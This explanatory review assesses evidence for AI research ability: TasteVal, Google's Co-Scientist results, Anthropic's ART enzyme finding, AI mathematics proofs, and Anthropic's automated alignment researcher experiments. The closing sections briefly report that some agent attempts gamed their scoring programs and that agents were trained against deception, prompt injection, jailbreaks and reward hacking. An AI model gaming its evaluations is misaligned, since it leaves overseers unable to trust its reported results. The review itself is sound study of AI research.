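Unlike these studies, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had people, 24 experts, work under the same conditions as the agents. The test has eight secret problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A fixed agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, called the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of GPU time. This largely removes the effect of differences in programming ability.

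The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ GPU time the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had an average multiplier of 2.3. It was compared with the best human attempt on each problem. At least two experts tried each problem, so the model did not always have to beat the best of all 24. With only eight problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

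Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the solutions were. They had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 final solutions from 18 models into four classes. A "tuned" solution follows a known recipe with different settings, a "composed" one combines published parts, and a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part. An "invented" solution has at least one structural part absent from the literature.

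The more efficient runs had more composed and modified solutions, but none of the 540 solutions was invented. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, contained no invented solutions either. The experts' solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, with none invented.

Agents in the other studies that only recombine known parts may be doing what good researchers also do when they have a clear target and a few days. The tests provide no evidence that people would have been more inventive under the same conditions, and SDPO shows only that people sometimes invent things under different conditions.

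The zero is somewhat uncertain because a language model did the sorting. Schopf and Färber found that models often avoid extreme verdicts on novelty, and "invented" is the most extreme of the four. A judge with a search engine can also usually find something that resembles part of an idea. The comparison between people and models is more reliable if the judge made the same kinds of mistakes with both.

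### Is designing the next experiment generation or selection?

An agent given an open research problem usually both generates hypotheses and selects among them, as one of Jaffe and Sherburn's examples illustrates. In this problem, which they left out of the test, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a much larger pool in nine languages. The score is the trained model's average performance across the languages. In the sample exchange, the first experiment gives each language an equal share, about 55 million tokens. The pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model trains on all of it more than four times.

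A Researcher might now suspect that the repetition is wasteful and that some of the Zulu share would be better given to Turkish. This hypothesis isn't in the instructions, so the Researcher has generated it. The instructions also list five schedules for changing the learning rate during training, and a Researcher who tries another of these is selecting. Both count as designing an experiment, and both can raise the score.

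The compute multiplier doesn't distinguish between generating hypotheses and selecting among them. Suppose one in 20 of an expert's experiments leads to an improvement, and all experiments take equally long. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 would need about nine experiments for each improvement. It might think of better experiments than the expert, or think of the same 20 and run the promising ones first. The Coder receives only the experiments that the Researcher decides to run, so the rejected ones don't count toward the score.

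Models have some ability to choose well among experiments before running them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The models' error was about halfway between the error from always predicting that the score won't change and the error that is unavoidable because training is partly random.

The validation score that the Researcher sees after each attempt also accounts for some of the selection. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score, along with the explanation of how scoring worked, for four of the problems. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few problems, the drops could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts had seen their scores. But the drops are consistent with the shadow evaluations,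 where agents had no score and judged their own progress badly.

Even when an agent isn't given a score to improve, someone has chosen the problem for it. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models with a leading political scientist. They found that the newest models designed better studies than the scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem.

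### How long the results will last

Some of these findings may already be out of date. The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, compared with 2.3 for Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An agent using a current model might test its hypotheses more carefully and reject fewer good ones.

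When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored the time taken and compared only final scores, the models' results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Modified solutions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol and have become more common, which is a modest sign that the kind of solution is changing. The models could be moving beyond recombination, or they might only have become better at adapting known parts.

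Rapid progress also makes the tests harder to repeat. Epoch AI can't use SDPO to test new models for originality because their training data probably includes it, and the paper on personality traits is now public too. Testing each new generation requires another hidden method or unpublished paper, so a newer model may seem more inventive only because its problem was easier.

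## Claimed discoveries in biology and mathematics

Someone who designs a test decides in advance what an agent receives. When a company or laboratory announces that an AI system has made a discovery, readers have to work out afterwards who contributed what. Five questions cover most of it:

- Who posed the problem? A well-chosen question can rule out most of the wrong answers.
- What did the system read? Besides the papers it found, this includes documents that people uploaded and anything in its training data.
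- How many candidates did it return? A correct hypothesis means more in a list of five than in a list of 500.
- Who chose among them? It may have been the system, an expert or both in turn.
- Was the idea already in print? Finding out takes a deliberate search for the source, like the one Gupta and Pruthi's experts made.

### Two days against ten years

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Co-Scientist, a group of agents that Google built on its Gemini models. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and can step in at any stage. Some agents search the literature and write hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent compares them in a tournament. Another agent then rewrites the best ones. The system therefore both generates hypotheses and selects among them.

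José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave Google's AI co-scientist a question that his group had already answered in unpublished work. The question concerned capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), pieces of DNA that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They move between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's head, or capsid, holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most phages infect only one species or even one strain, yet biologists had found identical cf-PICIs in many species.

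Dolan (2025) explains the group's solution in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but no tails. The heads leave the cell and join tails from phages that infect other species, which lets them inject the cf-PICI into new hosts. Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses within two days, and the first was that the heads can interact with a wide range of phage tails. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés at first suspected that someone had broken into his computer, and Google assured him that the system had not seen his files.

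The researchers posed the problem and knew it had an answer. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* confirms that they based the question on a topic they had already studied in unpublished experiments. Part of the discovery was noticing that identical cf-PICIs occur in distantly related species and that this is odd, and Co-Scientist did not contribute to that part.

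Gottweis and colleagues describe the system's background information as minimal, and Dolan reports that all of it was public. But New Scientist, in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists "superpowers"?* (2025), reported that the inputs included a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group, whose title already states that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. The group thought at the time that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later found that cf-PICI heads can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces that the system had put together.

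The case therefore resembles ResearchBench's composition task, in which a model receives the right ingredients and must combine them. Co-Scientist did generate the hypothesis, because the 2023 paper had not extended tail stealing to the phages of other species. The extension was small, but the specialists behind that paper had not made it, and Dolan reports that other leading models did not make it either. New Scientist suggested that Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the assumption that had held the researchers back. The answer alone can't show whether the system rejected that assumption for good reasons or never noticed it.

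Comparing two days with ten years is misleading for the same reason. Penadés's group spent part of its decade finding out that cf-PICIs make their own heads and take tails from phages, and Co-Scientist started from those results. The group also spent time proving its hypothesis by experiment, which Co-Scientist did not do. An early hint might still have saved the group years, as Google DeepMind claims. But it could have saved only the time between the 2023 findings and the idea of foreign tails, or the time the group would have needed to reach those findings by another route.

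Co-Scientist also selected among its hypotheses, ranking the matching one first of five. A random order would put it first one time in five, so this single case is weak evidence that the system ranks well. The researchers could recognise the right hypothesis immediately because they already knew the answer, while a laboratory that didn't know it would have had five plausible explanations, with one recommended.

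The other four hypotheses may be better evidence of what the system can add. Penadés told the BBC that all of them made sense and that his group was now studying one it had never considered. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that some of the five opened new lines of research in their laboratories. The researchers' question and their 2023 paper both pointed towards the first hypothesis, but they can't have hinted at an idea they had never had. However, a hypothesis worth studying may still turn out to be false, whereas the first is known to be true.

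### Drugs that somebody had already made

Co-Scientist's other laboratory results concern new uses for existing drugs and compounds, where the task is mostly selection. In the first leukaemia study, the system had to choose from pairings of 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. All 78,200 possible pairs were fixed beforehand, though there were too many for anyone to read. The model ranked the pairs and gave reasons.

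| Task | What people supplied | What experts chose to test | Worked in laboratory cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, approved drugs | The list of 2,300 drugs | 5 drugs, after reviewing the top 30 | 3 |
| Leukaemia, no earlier evidence | An instruction to avoid candidates already studied for this disease | 3 candidates from a ranked list | 1 |
| Liver fibrosis | A research area and a laboratory method | 3 top-ranked targets | 2 |

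Three successes out of five is hard to interpret because the study has no comparison with drugs that oncologists would have picked on their own, or with cancer drugs picked at random. One of the three, binimetinib, is an approved melanoma drug that doctors had already tried in a trial on leukaemia patients, with limited benefit. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, a new proposal about whom to treat that experiments on cells in a dish can't test.

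In the second study, Co-Scientist was asked for candidates without earlier evidence, and the one success was the compound KIRA6. Researchers had already explored KIRA6's target in leukaemia, though not with KIRA6, and Co-Scientist rated the idea as only moderately novel. KIRA6 halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for the non-leukaemia control cells. In two of the other three leukaemia lines, however, halving growth took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the compound would harm the control cells first.

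The liver study involved fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Gary Peltz, a professor at Stanford, told Dolan that he gave Co-Scientist a single, carefully prepared prompt. It specified a focus on epigenomic changes, which alter how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence, and tests on miniature livers grown from stem cells. From that starting point, the system proposed three classes of target. Drugs against two of them reduced fibrosis, including vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Peltz also picked two targets himself that had more support in the literature, but drugs against those failed.

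Google DeepMind presents this as a win for Co-Scientist, by two successes to none. But only five targets were tested, and both successes would fall among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. Google DeepMind also writes that Co-Scientist chose its three targets, whereas Gottweis and colleagues write that experts selected them from its top-ranked hypotheses.

People disagree about how new the idea was. It surprised Peltz, even though he was writing a grant application in the same area. He searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and found more than 180,000 on liver fibrosis, of which seven mentioned vorinostat and only two had directly tested it. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were all well known to reduce fibrosis and that there was nothing new in the result. Both can be right, because vorinostat belongs to a class of drugs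 called HDAC inhibitors, and a search for its name will miss papers about the rest of the class. Even by Peltz's count, two papers had already tested the drug, so the idea was neglected but already in the literature.

Co-Scientist can't reliably settle such disputes itself. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that it uses only openly available literature, so it may miss important earlier work behind paywalls, and that it has access to few negative results because scientists seldom publish them.

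### A pattern that an agent saw "by eye"

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. It claimed that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, with only high-level direction from scientists. CRISPR, the best-known tool for editing genes, comes from a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA.

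*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 one brief, which was to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, with no human input, agents planned tasks, carried them out, reviewed one another's work and opened new tasks. They collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

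One report described what Anthropic calls array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, found in phages. ART consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it and a row of evenly spaced repeats. An agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

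In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues make the strongest argument for crediting the system. Programs that search such large databases normally sort results by features chosen beforehand, so other oddities go unnoticed unless an expert reads the data. The agent's brief did not mention repeats. If the agent noticed them anyway, it did something that sorting by preset features could not do and that people don't have time to do for billions of proteins.

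In Peirce's scheme, the repeats are only the surprising fact that a hypothesis would explain. The agent's report implies a modest hypothesis, that the three parts belong to one system. Some evidence supports this. The repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, which in published data made up as much as 8% of one phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does. The comparison with CRISPR is based on the layout of the DNA, not on a demonstrated ability to edit genes.

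### The biologist who kept drafts in Claude

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a Spanish biologist, believes he found the system first. He says he described it in 2022 and shared the data with Claude (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that he used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private account. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove any connection. He thinks it more likely that people supplied more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

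The two findings could match for at least three reasons. The agent may have noticed the repeats independently, which is plausible because they are visible in the DNA. The scientists who wrote the brief may have known that this family of enzymes was promising. Or Mestre's material may have entered Claude's training data, in which case the finding was not new to the model. A literature search can't distinguish these possibilities because Mestre's work was unpublished.

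Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude identifying ART directly from the DNA, and they trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This is good evidence that the agent did not simply copy ART from a document during the run. It is weaker evidence that the finding did not come from training, because a model that had already learned about such repeats might examine the right stretch of DNA more closely and produce the same transcript. Ruling that out would require Anthropic to check whether Mestre's drafts were in the training data, and someone independent to compare his drafts with the preprint. Recul reports that Anthropic did not respond when CNN asked for comment.

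### Can the system be called the discoverer?

Some objections to Anthropic's announcement concern the size of the finding. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) cites a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary, though Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, found them intriguing and worth further study.

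Others object to how credit is divided. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. MIT Technology Review also reports the criticism that AI companies misrepresent science by presenting their systems as discoverers instead of instruments like the microscope, because scientific knowledge comes from many people and tools working together.

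In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in what is known, not on particular mental capacities such as awareness of one's own reasoning. They therefore reject the more philosophical objection that a discoverer has to understand what it has found. If they are right, an agent that lacks understanding could still be a discoverer, but it would have to close a gap. ART has so far opened a new gap, since biologists now have a system whose function they don't know.

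The audit doesn't depend on who deserves the title. People chose the enzyme family and the database, agents noticed the repeats and reduced thousands of candidates to 19 reports, and people then took ART into the laboratory. The long stretch without human input is evidence of autonomy, which King distinguishes from capability. A microscope can also run overnight without human input. The better evidence of capability is that one agent followed up something it had not been told to look for.

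### Proofs of other people's conjectures

A biological hypothesis can remain uncertain for years after a system generates it, whereas a valid proof settles whether a mathematical claim is true. A computer can check the proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. This removes the reliance on expert ratings and machine judges that weakens much of the evidence about other fields.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with computer-checkable code. Human readers have to check the rest. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem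 in mathematics.

That hypothesis dates from 1859, when Bernhard Riemann was studying a function, written ζ(*s*), that starts out as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and can be extended to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The values of *s* at which it equals zero control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Some of these zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann thought it very likely that all the others have a real part of exactly ½, but he couldn't prove it.

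Riemann generated the hypothesis. The question of whether it is true has only a few possible answers, and most mathematicians already believed it, so a machine would have earned no credit for answering "true". For 167 years no complete proof existed, so no training data could have contained one, and there was no list of candidate proofs to choose from. The same holds for any problem in OpenAI's collection that was genuinely open. These results establish that AI can generate long, correct arguments that were not in the existing record, on problems that capable people had tried and failed to solve.

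They also count against the suggestion that models can only generate trivial variations on what they have read. A long proof usually depends on new intermediate claims, called lemmas, each of which is a small hypothesis that someone has to think of before trying to prove it. A proof may still consist entirely of known techniques in a new combination, as the best solutions in *TasteVal* did, but that would be a weak criticism of a proof that settled the Riemann hypothesis.

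Part of the success may come from how easy it is to select good hypotheses in mathematics. A proof checker brings *s*, the chance of picking well in the earlier formula, close to 1. The imaginary System B, which generates a good hypothesis on only 0.01% of its draws, would then succeed about 95% of the time with 30,000 independent draws. A biologist can't run 30,000 experiments to find a good idea, so a system that is excellent at mathematics may be much less useful in a laboratory.

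A proof doesn't show whether its result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. A proof also doesn't show who suggested its main steps. If a mathematician proposes a strategy and a model fills in the details, the finished text can look the same as if the model had done everything, so auditors still need the record of their exchanges.

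The largest gap in the evidence is whether machines can choose questions worth pursuing. People had posed the Riemann hypothesis and the problems in OpenAI's collection, and had decided that they were worth solving. Computers can easily generate new mathematical statements. "Every even number between 1,000,000 and 1,000,100 is the sum of two primes" is precise and easy to check, but nobody needs to know it. A proof checker can confirm that such a statement is true, but not that it matters. Mathematicians judge a conjecture by what it explains and what other work it leads to, which may take decades to become clear. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine a future in which machines make the discoveries while mathematicians understand them and decide which questions to pursue. The published proofs are consistent with that division of labour, but they don't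 show that machines would be bad at the mathematicians' share of the work, because nobody tested them on it.

### Successes without a denominator

Suppose a system gives a correct and surprising answer to 2% of the questions that scientists ask it, and 200 laboratories each ask it one question. About four will have a remarkable result to report, and the other 196 will probably publish nothing. A system that gives such answers half of the time would produce about four reports from only eight laboratories. Someone who reads only the published reports can't tell the two systems apart, however carefully each result is documented.

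The published evidence for Co-Scientist doesn't give a success rate for its hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues used 203 research goals to show that the hypotheses improve as the system spends more time on them, but they measured the improvement with the system's own tournament ratings. They report favorable laboratory results for three topics and reasonably explain that large-scale testing would be infeasible. Most of the other hypotheses may be neither successes nor failures because nobody has tested them.

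The results were less striking when the questions were fixed beforehand and all the answers were reported. Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 research goals, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5. With only 11 goals, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

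Anthropic's run has a clearer denominator because the agents wrote 19 reports. If the scientists followed up all 19 and published the results, readers would know what share of the agents' choices led to a finding. That rate would cover only one run on one family of enzymes. A company could also repeat such runs until one went well, so readers would need to know how many runs there were.

Mathematicians have made more progress in counting failures. In February 2026, a group of them set First Proof, a challenge with ten unpublished research problems. Google DeepMind reports that its agent Aletheia solved six within the week allowed, the best result of any entrant. Because the four failures are also known, the result gives a success rate, although with only ten problems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's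 model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which puts the share it solved or made progress on at roughly 9%. This lower rate doesn't mean that OpenAI's model was weaker than Aletheia, because the setters of First Proof had already proved all ten of their results, whereas some of the 4,000 problems may be too hard for anyone to solve.

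## Automated alignment research with a score to improve

Two experiments Anthropic published in 2026 have a much fuller record of attempts. In each, researchers gave AI agents, which they call automated alignment researchers (AARs), an alignment research problem and a program that scored their solutions. Both problems are outcome-gradable, meaning that a number computed from the result measures how good a solution is. The agents outscored human researchers in both experiments, but the humans worked under very different conditions.

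### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the people. EleutherAI, a research group, describes the standard set-up. A weak teacher labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger student learns from those labels. A second copy of the strong model learns from the correct labels, and its result serves as the ceiling. The score is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

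PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 70% right has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that gets 60% right is no better than its teacher, so its PGR is 0.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The researchers supplied both models, the data without its correct labels, working code for several known methods, and a server that returned a PGR as often as the agents asked. The agents could also read one another's findings and code. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, or giving some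 training examples more weight than others.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. In the example above, a student with a PGR of 0.23 gets 64.6% right, and one with a PGR of 0.97 gets 79.4% right.

The two researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could try anything and had the researchers' code to start from. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have put in 112 hours in total. The figure of 0.23 is therefore a reasonable estimate of what known methods achieve on this task, but not of what two people could invent with as much time as the agents had.

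### Nine vague directions

Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without starting directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team achieved almost triple the human PGR, or just under 0.69. The directions therefore added about 0.3 to the PGR, more than the human researchers' score.

Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To measure this, the researchers sorted the ideas into eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix:

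entropy = −∑ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of agents working on each family. Nine agents on nine different families have an entropy of 3.2 bits. If six of them work on self-training and three on one other approach, the entropy is 0.9 bits, and if all nine choose the same approach, it is 0. The team with directions kept its variety, while the other team's soon fell.

In preliminary tests, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the agents did much worse with these than with vague directions. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and many that sounded well founded failed when the agents tried them. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' studies also overrated machine-generated ideas that had not yet been tried.

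The agents still generated the methods, because a direction such as reweighting the data does not specify one. But someone else had decided that the search should cover nine different areas, and the agents did not spread their search that way on their own.

### An "alien" method with a familiar name

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. They consider most of them intuitive but call one, Overlap Density, "alien". It achieved a PGR of 0.75 and works in four steps:

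1. The strong model converts each training example into an embedding.
2. A program scores each example on four signals: whether a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the embedding, whether similar examples have the same label, whether there are many similar examples, and whether the teacher was moderately unsure.
3. The program adds up the signals and keeps the top half of the examples, with an equal balance of labels.
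4. The student trains only on that half.

The teacher's label is more likely to be right when it fits a pattern the strong model can already detect, so the method discards many of the teacher's mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) had already described the main idea as an "overlap density mechanism". It distinguishes easy patterns, which a weak model can learn, from hard patterns, which only the strong model can use. Examples that contain both are valuable because the weak model can label them correctly from the easy pattern while the strong model learns the hard one. The agent's mix of four signals may be new to the literature, but the name and the central idea were more than a year old, and Opus 4.6 may well have learned them in training.

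The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks or models. The best one achieved a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, after the researchers had adjusted its settings. The second-best achieved 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. When the researchers adapted one method to train Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the best methods may still be untested on a production model. The researchers suspect they did not draw out Sonnet 4's own preferences well enough for the method to use. A high PGR on small models therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement on a production model, though one failed trial doesn't rule out success with another method.

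### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten common alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in text the model is processing). A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "Reliably" from the title.

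For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents received no starting direction, but they did receive recipes for known methods, including the settings, which four other agents had written after surveying the literature. The instructions also named the benchmarks and gave a one-line hint for each. For a benchmark on made-up facts, the hint was to answer using only what the source passage states.

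Like PGR, the score measures how much of a gap a method closes, here the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. A program calculates this fraction for each of three to five benchmarks and takes the geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 10% of three gaps scores ∛(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1), or 34%, although the ordinary average is 47%. If the model doesn't improve on one of the benchmarks, the score is 0. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

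For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, but could not test or revise it. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the ideas.

| Failure | Human ideas | Best human result | Agents' attempts | Agents' best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 163 | 82% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 162 | 41% |
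| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 151 | 79% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 221 | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 152 | 67% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 44 | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 170 | 60% |

The human results here include ideas that failed the check on general abilities, which favors the human researchers, but the agents still won every time. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents learned from dozens of scores while the human researchers had none to learn from.

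Anthropic's own summary reports a larger gap for deception, with 85% for the agents and 20% for people. The 85% is the average of only the winning methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas, which favors the agents. The best agent method in the table leads the best human idea by 14 points.

### The best of about 150 attempts

As with ideas chosen by a novelty judge, the highest of many scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. If *n* methods are equally good and their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of σ, then

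expected best score = true quality + σ × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. For a single attempt it is 0, and for 150 attempts it is about 2.65.

The benchmarks average about 200 questions each, which allows a rough estimate of σ. A model that gets half of 200 questions right has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If a perfect score is 50 points above the original model's, this error is 7% of the gap, and combining four benchmarks halves it to about 3.5%. The best of 150 equally good methods would then appear to close about nine points more of the gap than it really does. This estimate is probably too high, because the methods differed in quality, which reduces the role of luck. Even so, luck could account for a good part of the 14-point lead on deception, but not for the 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

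Chen and colleagues therefore tested the methods on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They also used Petri, a program in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another over several turns and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. The selected methods made the models safer in almost every case, so the improvements extended beyond the benchmarks the agents had seen.

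The same audits suggest that choosing the best method added little. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard.

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winning method was no safer than a middling one. The benchmarks helped rule out bad methods, including one that was worse than no training, but were much less useful for telling good methods apart. This evidence covers only a few methods and two failures, and the middling methods had already benefited from what the agents learned from earlier scores.

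In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to analyse recordings of Quran recitation. One agent's apparently decisive lead over another disappeared once the researchers announced they would also test the programs on withheld data. In both of Anthropic's experiments, some attempts also gamed the score instead of solving the problem, and the researchers excluded those they detected.

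Chen and colleagues also had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is a better result on a production model than Wen and colleagues got with Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agent could test its ideas on the model itself. But the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, and the agent was optimising its score on the same Petri audit used to measure the result.

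### A person and an agent have the same idea

The best human idea for reducing deception and the agents' winning method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The descriptions of both cite the same earlier paper on this kind of training.

The human idea concentrates training on prompts where the model gives in, while the agent's method adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one statement is true, such as one prompt naming Sydney as the capital of Australia and the other naming Canberra. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it doesn't contradict everything it reads. The instructions did not contain this technique, so the agent generated it, but as a refinement of an already published approach.

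Most of the agents' work followed published approaches even more closely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

The methods differed more than these percentages suggest. According to Anthropic, the agents working on sycophancy added activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal state as it writes, to produce cleaner training examples. When Chen and colleagues let the model learn from its own answers but prohibited steering, the best method closed 18.7% of the gap, compared with 26.4% without restrictions. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference may be partly luck. Steering is also a published technique, but the agents had to work out how to combine it with learning from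 the model's own answers.

Chen and colleagues then tried to force more originality. In two more runs, agents could train a model only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the method's surprise above 60 out of 100. The winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Some of the rise was inevitable, because the filter used the same scale and Sonnet 5 was one of the three models that gave the final scores. Small changes in the prompt can also change how models rate novelty.

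| Best method | Surprise | Safety gap closed | Petri audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, no filter | 39 | 23% | Safer than with the filter |
| Sycophancy, with filter | 64 | 34% | Barely safer than the untrained model |
| Power seeking, no filter | 42 | 41% | Less safe than with the filter |
| Power seeking, with filter | 66 | 41% | Much safer than without the filter |

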